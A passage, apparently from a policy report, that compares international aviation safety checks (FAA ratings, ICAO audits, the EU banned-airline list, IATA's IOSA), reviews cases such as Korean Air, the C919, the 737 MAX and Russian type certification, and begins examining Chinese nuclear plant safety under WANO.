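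It joined under protest, calling two articles of the convention discriminatory because they kept some states from joining, according to a statement reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The articles set extra hurdles for most countries outside the United Nations, a group that then included its ally East Germany. Saudi Arabia said in a note to its own adherence that it would invoke the convention's wartime article against Israel. Both governments still accepted the same technical rules as their opponents.

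The Soviet Union probably joined ICAO when it did because Aeroflot's foreign network was growing. Aeroflot's crews already had to follow ICAO's rules abroad, and membership gave Moscow a say in them. Joining is weak evidence that domestic flying changed, because ICAO's standards for airline operations apply to international flights. The Soviet government also continued to conceal most domestic crashes from the public.

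### Four checks and their penalties

The main checks on foreign airlines come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ICAO, the EU and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association. IATA's check is called the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). The penalties for failing some of these checks include the loss of codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own name.

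| | FAA rating | ICAO audit | EU list | IOSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is judged | A country's regulator | A country's regulator | One airline, or all of a country's airlines | One airline |
| Main evidence | A week's visit, with a checklist | Answers to standard questions, checked by auditors | Inspections, other bodies' audits and hearings | An audit at the airline |
| What is published | Category 1 or 2 | Scores by subject and the gravest concerns | Names of banned airlines | Names of airlines that pass |
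| Cost of failure | Frozen US services, no US codeshares | No direct penalty | Loss of EU airspace | No registration, and no IATA membership |

**The FAA's ratings.** In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA began developing a way to assess foreign regulators in 1991 and launched its programme in 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team of a leader, safety inspectors and a lawyer spends about a week with the foreign regulator. The team looks at eight elements of oversight, including legislation, trained staff, licensing, surveillance and the ability to get problems fixed. The FAA puts a country that falls short on any of them in Category 2. It can also skip the visit and rely on other sources.

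The country can respond before the FAA publishes the category. The detailed report goes to the country's regulator and to US officials, so the public learns that oversight is deficient but not why. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but cannot add any. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains that they can still add flights through a wet lease, hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline whose regulator has passed.

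A well-run airline can therefore lose business because of its government's failings, which gives it a reason to press for reform. Its American partners lose business too. Mexico News Daily's *US restores Mexico's aviation safety rating to Category 1* reported that US airlines could again sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names when the FAA restored Mexico's rating in 2023, after more than two years. Thailand took more than nine years to recover its rating. In the final reassessment, the FAA identified 36 problems, which Thailand resolved between November 2024 and March 2025, according to its regulator, CAAT (2025).

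Few countries are in Category 2 at any one time. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), dated 18 April, lists only Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2, and puts China in Category 1. But the FAA drops countries that have had no air links with the United States for some time, so the short list is little evidence of safety standards in the rest of the world. The threat of a Category 2 rating also depends on a country wanting American routes. In July 2026 Nigeria's regulator said it was ready for a reassessment, in talks that also covered a Nigerian airline's plan to fly to New York, according to the NCAA's *Nigeria Ready for FAA Category 1 Reassessment* (2026).

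Since 1999 ICAO has audited states against the same eight elements, but it gives each state a percentage score, the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO reported that the world average reached 69 per cent in 2025. States do better at passing laws than at enforcing them. At the end of 2024, they averaged only 57 per cent for resolving known safety problems, according to an ICAO paper for member states. ICAO also publicly flags its most serious findings, called "significant safety concerns", and nine of these remained open in six states.

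ICAO imposes no penalty itself, but others can. The EU uses ICAO's audit results in deciding on bans, and the FAA may also draw on outside evidence. The scores can be badly out of date by the time they are used. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025, which produced 2,862 findings, and it closed 985 findings. At 20 activities a year, it would take more than nine years to get round the 187 states it has covered. Serkan Simitcioglu, who ran IOSA for over a decade before joining ICAO in 2026, said there was a clear need to consider an expiry date for old results.

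A score can also change quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Some of that rise probably reflects real reform, but a state preparing for a visit will also work on the items the auditors check. ICAO has recently trained more than 110 auditors to check whether a country uses its procedures for overseeing airlines' safety management or only has them on paper.

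In January 2004 a charter flight by the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline on safety grounds, but passengers in France did not know this. The EU responded with a law requiring a common public list of banned airlines, which was first published in 2006.

The European Commission decides which airlines go on the EU Air Safety List, with advice from a committee of experts from the member states. They draw on ICAO and FAA findings and on checks of foreign aircraft at European airports, and they judge airlines by ICAO's standards even where the EU's are stricter. An airline can submit evidence and ask for a hearing (EUbusiness, *New EU Air Safety List*, 2019). If this does not persuade them, the airline cannot fly to or over the EU with its own aircraft, though it can still use wet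 leases.

As of June 2026 the EU was banning 154 airlines, up from 129 in December 2024. Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), a reprint of the Commission's press release, attributes 126 of the bans to poor oversight in 16 countries. Another 22 cover Russian airlines, which the EU listed after the invasion of Ukraine, and six cover individual airlines from other countries. North Korea's Air Koryo may still fly certain aircraft types to the EU, so the EU does not ban every airline from a hostile state.

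Being publicly listed also hurts an airline's business. In a survey for the Commission, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would go ahead and book with an airline on the list, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). But just 12 per cent said they check the list before flying, so listing threatens bookings less than the 8 per cent figure alone suggests.

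The Commission says countries under scrutiny improve their oversight to stay off the list. That may be true, but countries already on it often stay there. Of the 15 countries under blanket bans in November 2023, 14 were still under them in June 2026. The exception, Kyrgyzstan, came off the list after 20 years. Its regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven in operation, according to ch-aviation (2026). A ban is unlikely to accomplish much where a government lacks inspectors and its airlines earn little from Europe.

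### IOSA, a club that helps people join

Airlines used to audit their codeshare partners separately, so an airline with several partners hosted several teams asking similar questions. IATA introduced IOSA in 2003 to replace these visits with one audit whose results airlines could share. Auditors examine an airline's management, flight operations, maintenance and other departments. The airline must correct every failure to meet a required standard before it can go on the public register, and must renew its registration, traditionally every two years. The audit report stays confidential unless the airline agrees to share it.

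IATA decided in 2006 to make registration under its safety audit a condition of membership, with a deadline at the end of 2008. Between 2006 and 2008, 21 airlines left the association, fewer than one in ten of its members. Airlines also leave because of mergers and bankruptcies, so at most 21 left because of the audit.

This makes IOSA a certification club, with the outside auditors that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked in its first decade. IATA also acted partly like a reputation collective. It paid for experts to help weak carriers, many of them in Africa and Latin America, prepare for the audit, but a true collective would also have kept the 21 carriers as members.

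IATA's mix of help and exclusion suits an industry in which a crash can send passengers to competitors or frighten them away from flying altogether. IATA softened the exclusion by opening its audit register to non-member airlines, so a carrier that has left can return by passing the audit. The help does little for an airline whose owner will not pay for the repairs and training that auditors demand.

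### Korean Air

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. American investigators found that the captain had mishandled the approach and that the other two crew members had failed to monitor and challenge him. They also faulted the airline for its training and the FAA for limiting a warning system at Guam that could have alerted the controllers.

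In April 1999 a Korean Air cargo flight crashed shortly after leaving Shanghai, killing all three crew members and five people on the ground. The crew had confused metres with feet. ICAO's standards allow either unit for altitude, and China used metres while most countries used feet.

Delta Air Lines and Air France suspended their codeshares with Korean Air within days. President Kim Dae-jung said publicly that the airline's accidents were damaging the whole country's standing, and the airline's founder gave up the chairmanship. That December a third aircraft, a cargo 747, crashed after take-off from Stansted, near London, killing all four people on board. The instrument that showed the captain how far the aircraft was banking had failed. The first officer had a working one but did not speak up.

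In 2000 David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, took charge of Korean Air's flight operations. The airline brought in an outside company to train and test its pilots, and gave less weight to seniority and old military connections in promotions.

The FAA moved South Korea to Category 2 on 17 August 2001. Korean Air and Asiana could no longer add flights to the United States, and Asiana lost its codeshare with American Airlines. The transport minister lost his job within a week. The government revised its aviation law and hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored the rating on 6 December. Delta resumed its codeshare with Korean Air in 2002. In 2008 South Korea scored nearly 99 per cent in an ICAO audit, then the best result in the world.

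The FAA cannot have started the reforms at Korean Air, because it acted 20 months after the airline's last fatal accident and well after Greenberg had arrived. Its effect on the regulator is much clearer, because the government took less than four months to make changes it had put off for years.

Delta's influence is harder to isolate. The suspensions by Delta and Air France and the president's criticism all came within about a week after the Shanghai crash, and Korean Air's managers had also just lost colleagues and aircraft. Korean Air would probably have faced some reform even without Delta. But the president could only demand better flying, while an executive from Delta knew how another large airline trained its crews. Delta also had a direct interest in the result because some passengers on Korean Air flights held Delta tickets.

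Korean Air had three fatal accidents in the 1990s and none in the following 25 years. At the 1990s rate, it would have had seven or eight. Some of the improvement may be a return to normal after an unlucky decade, and better aircraft helped every airline, but a gap that large is hard to explain by luck alone.

South Korea still had a fatal crash after the recovery, while it was in Category 1. In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet landed on its belly at Muan, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure, and 179 people died. The FAA's assessments do not cover airports, so the rating would not have revealed the danger of that structure.

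### Do airlines that pass have fewer accidents?

Airlines on the IOSA register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines, according to InTravelReport (2026), which summarises IATA's annual safety report. Across all airlines, IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, a rate of 1.32 per million.

Together, these rates imply that registered airlines made about 30 million of the flights and had about 30 of the accidents, while the others made about 8 million and had about 21. The others' accident rate was therefore 2.6 times as high. With so few accidents, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.5 to 4.5. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its size is quite uncertain.

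It is much less clear how much of the gap the audit causes. Airlines choose whether to apply, and those with poor maintenance have more reason not to. Registered airlines are also more likely to be large and to fly modern jets between well-equipped airports. A small carrier flying turboprops into mountain airstrips would have more accidents even if it followed every IOSA standard.

Routes alone can make a big difference to an airline's safety record. In research on the 1980s and 1990s, Arnold Barnett of MIT found that airlines from rich and developing countries had similar safety records on the routes where they competed, although their overall records differed widely. A fair test of the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) would compare the change in an airline's safety record after registration with the change at unregistered airlines that flew similar aircraft on similar routes. Even that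 test could mislead if new managers both improved safety and applied for the audit.

Comparisons based on FAA ratings can also mislead because the FAA can reassess a country whenever it suspects a problem, such as after a run of crashes. Accidents would then tend to fall after a downgrade even if the downgrade had no effect, because a bad run rarely continues. ICAO audits nearly every state, so its scores avoid this problem. But rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better airports, and a regulator may have changed since it was scored.

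The EU's list is the hardest to test because many of the banned airlines are tiny. An airline with 10,000 flights a year and the average accident rate would have one accident about every 76 years. Even at ten times that rate, it would average nearly eight years between accidents. The Commission and researchers cannot wait that long, so they have to judge most small airlines by inspection results.

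Worldwide figures also vary a lot from year to year. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. IATA, which uses different definitions, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before. A single year's figures are therefore very weak evidence about any of the four checks.

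The evidence supports using IOSA registration as a sign of a safer airline, but it does not show that registering an unsafe airline would cut its accident rate by more than half. The case for ratings and bans rests more on the steps governments took to escape them, such as South Korea's in 2001, than on accident counts.

### What pilots and investigators add

Pilots see how their airline operates on every flight, so they can notice hazards that an auditor visiting for a few days might miss. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

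The FAA set up a national reporting system in response and asked NASA to run it from 1976, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. Britain started a similar scheme in 1982, and Canada, Australia, South Korea and other countries followed.

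Pilots' unions made it possible to collect data from flight recorders as well. Airlines analyse this data for signs of trouble, such as approaches that are too fast, but a manager could also use it to punish a crew. Many airlines therefore agreed with their unions that only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, may identify and contact the crew. IATA runs an exchange in which airlines pool such data without names, so that each airline can compare its approaches to an airport with its competitors' approaches. A reputation collective depends on this kind of private comparison, which airlines could hardly offer without their pilots' consent.

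Professional bodies spread these practices between countries. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), founded in 1948, sends experts to ICAO's technical panels and trains pilots to assist in investigations. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators, whose members come from governments, manufacturers, airlines and unions, holds a yearly seminar on recent cases. There, an investigator from a country with few accidents can learn how others recover a damaged recorder or interview a surviving crew.

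ICAO's standards also cover accident investigation, as IFATCA's *Making SARPs* notes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, and investigators are not supposed to assign blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, but the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. A rival state can therefore take part in an inquiry into its own aircraft and apply the lessons at home.

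Many states have adopted the rule on accident investigation but cannot carry it out. At the end of 2024, investigation had the lowest average score of any subject in ICAO's audits, at 56 per cent. A small country may go years without a major accident, so keeping trained investigators ready is expensive relative to how often it needs them.

Annex 13 also does not stop prosecutors from opening their own case. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a trainee controller mixed up their flight numbers, and one dived to avoid the other, injuring about 100 people. Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor with professional negligence, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. Controllers' and pilots' associations objected that the verdict would discourage others from reporting mistakes. The victims had a reasonable claim to hold someone responsible,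 but a controller who expects a criminal trial has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible.

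## Accepting another state's approval of an aircraft

Airline audits mostly leave out aircraft design, because a regulator has already approved it through a separate procedure, type certification. A type certificate records a regulator's finding that a design meets its airworthiness rules. When an airline in another country wants to register an aircraft of that design, that country's regulator can repeat the work, accept the first regulator's finding, or check only the parts it has doubts about.

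### How one approval leads to another

The manufacturer applies to its home regulator, and the two first settle which rules apply, normally those in force on the date of application. The regulator adds "special conditions" for features the rules do not cover. For example, when Russia's Ilyushin company wanted an American certificate for its Il-96T freighter, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1997) proposed extra rules for a landing gear leg under the middle of the fuselage, because the existing rules were written for a more conventional layout.

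The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, ground tests or flight tests. Test pilots stall the aircraft, shut down an engine in mid-air and land in strong crosswinds. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues the type certificate. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals. The home regulator remains responsible for the design in service, so it has to watch for problems across the worldwide fleet and order repairs.

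A second regulator can then validate the certificate. Under the procedures that the United States and China agreed in 2017, which the FAA (2018) has explained, the importing regulator considers 15 "safety elements". If none of them applies, it approves the design within 35 working days without technical review. If one or more apply, it examines the parts of the design that they concern. The first product of its type from the other country gets a full technical validation, which has no time limit. China has the same rights over American designs, and according to FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)* (2025), the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) sets the requirements and the work plan.

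Three of the safety elements depend on lists that each regulator draws up about the other. The lists cover significant differences between the two countries' rules, subjects that need special attention, and areas where one regulator does not yet have enough confidence in the other. The FAA publishes the first two lists but gives the third only to companies preparing or considering an application.

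A government that wants to export aircraft has a good reason to copy the importing country's rules, since every significant difference gives the foreign regulator more to examine. It also has a reason to protect its own regulator's reputation. If that regulator approves one aircraft carelessly, foreign regulators will examine the next one more closely, even if another company built it.

### Soviet and Russian aircraft

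In December 1990 the Soviet Union asked the United States for an agreement on airworthiness, as Lopez reported in Flight International. The FAA began the technical work in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a joint body of former Soviet republics, took over certification.

Elizabeth Yoest, a senior FAA certification official, told Lopez that the FAA wanted the committee to understand American standards and apply them as the FAA would, monitor aircraft in service, and be independent of the organisations that designed them. Independence was the difficult requirement, because the committee's small certification office relied on the design bureaus for money and technical support.

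Russia copied the rules fairly closely, including the American part numbers. In 1994 it replaced the Soviet code for large aircraft with AP-25, after extensive work to align the new code with the FAA's Part 25 and its European equivalent.

The Russians also let the FAA watch them work. In a "shadow certification", FAA specialists follow their foreign counterparts through the approval of a real aircraft to judge whether they are competent. The Russians chose two new designs with American engines, the Il-96T and the small Il-103. Progress was slow, mainly because Ilyushin was short of money and did not supply the data. An American industry official told Lopez that the FAA took nearly two years to convince the Russians that the work would not proceed without the data.

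Some working methods changed as a result. Ilyushin had kept drawings to match each aircraft, with no baseline design to compare them with. The Russian certifiers spent about nine months developing an American-style system for controlling differences between aircraft, as Lopez described in a later article. This system is better evidence of diffusion than the new code, because it changed what engineers did.

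The recognition that followed was narrow. The two governments signed an aviation safety agreement in September 1998, and the FAA certified the Il-103 that December. The shadow certification had taken five years, while certifying a similar American aircraft took three on average. The agreement covered small metal aircraft with American engines and large freighters with Western engines and avionics. It left out the Il-96M, the passenger version of the Il-96T, even though both used the same engines. The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Design Approval, Production Activities, Export Airworthiness Approval* (1998) also excluded anything that the Soviet Union had approved under its old rules.

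The FAA certified the Il-96T on 2 June 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Russia's objections. Concise Aerospace's *US awards type certificate to Il-96M/T* (1999) reports that, according to the American ambassador in Moscow, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had both supported the project at critical stages. American companies also wanted the certificate, because Pratt & Whitney had invested $80 million in the aircraft and Rockwell-Collins $50 million. Political involvement and commercial interests therefore do not always slow recognition.

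The certificate mattered to lenders as well as regulators. Duffy reported in Flight International that the US Export-Import Bank would finance Aeroflot's purchase only if the aircraft were registered in a Western country. This held up deliveries until the FAA approved the design, and by then the loan agreement had lapsed. Ilyushin had built only one Il-96T, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Jumbo Jet Flies Into Uncertain Skies*. Trade in the other direction was easier. The Interstate Aviation Committee had already certified a version of the Boeing 777, clearing Aeroflot to fly it, according to GE Aerospace's *GE90 Engine Certified by CIS; to Power Aeroflot 777 Aircraft* (1998).

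In December 2014 Russia gave the committee's airworthiness work to its Federal Air Transport Agency, but the FAA did not extend its trust in the committee to the agency. Almost six years later, the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain Russia Type Certificate (TC)* (2020) still called for closer American involvement in reviewing Russian products until the agency had earned the FAA's confidence.

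### The ARJ21

China won its first American certificate in March 1995, for the Y-12, a 19-seat turboprop. A passenger jet was a much bigger test. The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) first flew its 90-seat ARJ21 in November 2008. China's aviation regulator, CAAC, judged it against a Chinese code, CCAR-25, which has the same number and subject as the American Part 25, according to AviationPros' *ARJ21-700 Aircraft Obtains the First Type Certificate for Jets in China* (2014).

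The FAA opened an office in Shanghai in March 2007 to help CAAC with the ARJ21. The help was partly self-interested, since the Los Angeles Times' *FAA opens China office to foster cooperation* reported that the move was likely to boost American aviation sales in China. A shadow certification began in 2010. FlightGlobal explained at the time that COMAC could apply for an FAA certificate if CAAC passed.

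FAA staff followed selected tests of the ARJ21 from planning to results, including flights in natural ice and a braking test at maximum energy. Luo Ronghuai, who ran the ARJ21 project, said in the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015) that COMAC spent four years looking for suitable ice in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, and finished the tests in North America. He also said that CAAC had only 30 to 40 people for certification and COMAC's Shanghai centre had 50 to 60, while Boeing had more than 250 working on flight-test certification in Seattle alone. A new regulator could learn a lot from watching the FAA, but it could not quickly acquire that many experienced people.

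CAAC certified the ARJ21 on 30 December 2014. The shadow certification ended a few months later without American recognition of the aircraft. *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* (Govindasamy and Miller, 2015) reports that people close to COMAC said the FAA had moved slowly, partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never meant to certify this version through the shadow process and that COMAC planned a later version to meet American standards.

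The aircraft had real technical problems. In 2012 Reuters found that many design flaws had delayed approval even by CAAC, which had strong reasons to want the aircraft in service. These problems explain the years before 2014 better than the breakdown afterwards, about which neither regulator has published much.

The FAA eventually gave CAAC's system some recognition. The 2017 procedures let China submit any type of product for validation, though a first passenger jet would still face the full review. The ARJ21 had no FAA certificate by March 2024, and its only foreign customer was an Indonesian airline, according to Fortune (2024).

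### The C919

COMAC's next aircraft, the C919, competes directly with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. CAAC certified it in September 2022 under the same Chinese code, and it entered service in 2023. COMAC then focused on getting approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An aviation safety agreement between the EU and China, in force since 2020, provides the legal basis for that approval.

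EASA's review has four stages (Aviation A2Z, 2026). EASA first studies the design, then checks evidence from the ground, then flies the aircraft, and finally closes any open findings before issuing a certificate. In April 2025 its executive director, Florian Guillermet, said the work might take another three to six years (AviTrader, 2025). That would put approval between 2028 and 2031, rather than in 2025 as COMAC had once hoped.

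China has given EASA a good deal of access. According to Air Data News, European pilots and technicians have had a near-permanent presence in Shanghai, and CAAC has arranged help from Chinese airlines. The first heavy maintenance checks on C919s in service should also give foreign inspectors data on the aircraft's durability (Chen, 2026, *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*).

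By July 2026 the flight tests of the C919 were nearly over. Two people with knowledge of the work, cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026), said the pilots had put the aircraft through deliberate stalls and spins and had found "no major hardware risks". They also said that a certificate was not imminent. Because the quoted finding covers only hardware, it does not show what EASA thinks of the software or the supporting analysis.

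Chinese airlines can fly the C919 abroad without a certificate from EASA, and the aircraft made its first international flight in August 2026 (Euronews, *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?*, 2026). European airlines cannot adopt it without one, and buyers elsewhere also care about EASA's decision. An executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said Western certification would improve the aircraft's chances (Chen, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*, 2026).

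### The 737 MAX

Regulators had long relied on the FAA's reputation in the same way. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Boeing had given the aircraft new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On both flights a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

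China's regulator grounded the country's MAXs on 11 March, before any other major regulator acted. That day, the FAA told other countries that the aircraft was still airworthy. The EU grounded it on 12 March, and Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA based its decision on satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix.

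Investigators then looked at how the FAA had approved MCAS. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such people at Boeing. A regulator cannot employ a specialist for every component, so it must delegate some work, but the FAA had delegated work on a system it did not understand. Boeing had first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and later raised this to 2.5 degrees, which key FAA officials did not know. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

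The FAA also asked for an outside review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including EASA and China's CAAC. The FAA had stopped shadowing CAAC four years earlier. In October 2019 the review reported that the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, that too few of its specialists had been involved, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing delegated work.

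Foreign regulators had missed the danger as well, because validation concentrates on what is new or doubtful and the FAA had not flagged MCAS as either. Brazil's regulator came closest to noticing it, listing MCAS among the differences that pilots needed to learn. After the crashes, EASA and Canada had their own pilots test the modified aircraft, and each regulator decided separately when it could return to service.

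| Regulator | Grounded | Cleared | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | Software that compares two sensors, rerouted wiring, simulator training |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | The FAA's changes, plus a way for crews to silence a false stall warning |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | Much the same as Canada's, plus a ban on using the autopilot for certain precise approaches |
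| CAAC | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | Design changes and new pilot training |

The extra conditions were small compared with the changes that all the regulators required. The larger change was in how regulators treated one another. EASA said it would examine American designs more closely, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. The FAA's weak oversight thus harmed Boeing first through the grounding and then through slower approval of its later aircraft.

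### Trade, politics or safety?

Many people in the industry suspect that regulators use safety as a cover for trade policy. China's early grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an obvious case to suspect, because China and the United States were in a trade war in March 2019 and COMAC was developing a competitor to the aircraft.

But safety alone was reason enough to ground the MAX. It had made roughly 650,000 flights. Had it been as safe as the previous generation of 737s, which had at most about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, the expected number of crashes would have been at most about 0.13, and the chance of two or more would have been under 1 per cent. A regulator could therefore conclude that something was probably wrong without knowing the cause. China also had the world's largest MAX fleet, nearly 100 aircraft, so the grounding was expensive for its own airlines. American allies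 with no such quarrel also grounded the MAX within two days.

China's slow return to flying the MAX is harder to explain. CAAC had said it wanted approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings about the crashes, which are reasonable demands. Yet EASA had been satisfied almost a year before CAAC was. Chinese airlines then waited until January 2023 to fly passengers on the MAX again. The pandemic explains much of that wait, since strict controls kept domestic travel low until December 2022. But deliveries of new MAXs resumed only in January 2024, a year after the type returned to service in China. The pandemic does not explain that delay, and politics or commerce probably played a part in it.

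EASA's slow review of the C919 raises the suspicion that Europe is protecting Airbus, since EASA is an EU agency and Airbus is a European company. EASA and COMAC seem to have begun joint work about 2021, judging by a 2025 interview with EASA's director, Guillermet, reported by Avioradar. If his forecast is right, the review will take seven to ten years in total. Yoest said the FAA typically takes five to eight years to assess a new partner country.

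A slow review is also to be expected for a country's first large passenger jet. CAAC itself approved the C919 more than five years after its first flight. The aircraft also poses little threat to Airbus so far. COMAC had delivered 37 C919s by July 2026, and CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes a 35 per cent fall in the company's deliveries that year to trade tensions that restricted its supply of Western engines and avionics. Executives at Airbus and Boeing have said that they see no short-term threat, though they would be unlikely to say otherwise in public. As of March 2024 no European airline had asked EASA to hurry, so part of the delay may reflect a lack of demand.

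The clearest sign of political pressure is China's delay in approving European jets. Early in 2026 about 20 finished Airbus jets could not enter China because CAAC had not given final approval. Airbus called this an "administrative topic". Reuters' *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* relayed a Bloomberg report that China was signalling its impatience over COMAC's certification, but Reuters could not confirm the report at first. Two people familiar with the matter later gave a similar account in Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026). EASA said only that the work was progressing with full Chinese cooperation.

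If China was trying to force a quick approval, it had not succeeded by July. The episode also gave Airbus a commercial reason to want the C919 approved, because Airbus has far more to lose in China than COMAC can yet take from it in Europe. EASA could address much of the suspicion by publishing the requirements the C919 still has to meet, since it would have little to list if the delay had no technical grounds. However, the list could reveal COMAC's design secrets to competitors, so COMAC would have to agree to its publication.

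## China's reactors and airlines as a test

The slow European review of the C919 concerns how well China designs aircraft. China has been operating foreign-designed aircraft and reactors for much longer, and has a good record. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China "often leads the world in a lot of these metrics". He and Li have studied whether and how international industry associations helped China achieve this.

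### A hard case for the theory

China is a hard test of the theory that foreign influence improves safety. It has an authoritarian government and rapid growth, which analysts expect to cause accidents. Many of the people offering advice came from the United States and its allies, and China is powerful enough to ignore a visiting team. An association that could improve safety there could probably do so in smaller and friendlier countries.

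China was an easy case in one respect, though, because it bought technology abroad and so had good reason to listen to people who knew how to run it. In the 1990s its airlines depended heavily on American and European jets, and its first large nuclear plant had French reactors.

Ding and Li compare civil aviation, nuclear power and chemicals. Their airline figures cover 1994 to 2008, their reactor evidence covers the 1990s to the late 2010s, and their chemical case includes disasters in 2015 and 2019. They used interviews and Chinese-language records but did not interview any Chinese practitioners. This is a real gap because a foreign reviewer can describe what a team recommended, but only people who stayed at the plant know whether crews changed their habits because of the review, an order from Beijing or a new manager.

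If safety improved after an association arrived, the association could have been working as a reputation collective or as a certification club. A collective would admit operators with poor records, keep its comparisons of operators private, and spend its effort on the weakest ones. A club would do none of these things, so a researcher can check for them to tell the two apart.

All three predictions are about how an association behaves. They could hold even if the association achieved nothing, so its effect on safety needs separate evidence.

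### Reactors

China's first home-designed reactor, at Qinshan, south-west of Shanghai, began supplying power in December 1991. Two French reactors followed in 1993 and 1994 at Daya Bay, about 50 kilometres from Hong Kong. The Chernobyl accident had affected Daya Bay's owners before the plant produced any electricity, because about a million people in Hong Kong signed a petition against the plant after the accident.

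WANO collects the same indicators from all its members, including unplanned shutdowns, the readiness of backup safety systems, workers' radiation doses and fuel leaks. It combines them into an index with a maximum of 100. Ding and Li report that Chinese plants improved on WANO's indicators. The Chinese government stated in a 2019 white paper that no Chinese plant had ever had an event of Level 2 or higher on the international scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and on which Three Mile Island was rated 5.

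That clean record could easily be luck. By the end of 2025 China had accumulated roughly 700 reactor-years of operation, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The world has had three major accidents at power reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, China would be expected to have had about 0.1 accidents, so even if its reactors were only as safe as the world average, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of a clean record.

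The indicators are more useful because they measure common events, but the operators supply the data. The two largest operators, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN), also announce how many of their reactors have scored 100, so outsiders learn much more about the good plants than about the bad ones.

Between 2016 and 2018, Chinese plants hosted 29 WANO reviews and three IAEA reviews. WANO keeps its reports private and the IAEA often publishes its own, so the imbalance fits the prediction about confidentiality. However, China connected 15 new reactors to the grid in those three years, and WANO reviews new reactors before they start, so up to half of the 29 reviews may be due to new construction. American and Japanese plants had also hosted few IAEA teams, so the preference for WANO is not unique to China.

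Qinshan provides some support for the prediction about helping weak operators. In July 1998 its operator shut the reactor down because of internal damage, and repairs took 14 months. A certification club would have had no reason to help such a plant, so the recovery plan that followed matters to Ding and Li's argument. But the American company Westinghouse did the repair as a commercial job, as a supplier would for any paying customer.

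At Ningde, a plant in Fujian province that started up after Fukushima, reviewers found written procedures covered in dust. Staff had the right documents but evidently were not using them. A regulator who checked only that the procedures existed would have passed the plant, but experienced operators notice when procedures go unused. The episode doesn't show whether staff then began to use the procedures, and follow-up has been a weak point of WANO's reviews elsewhere.

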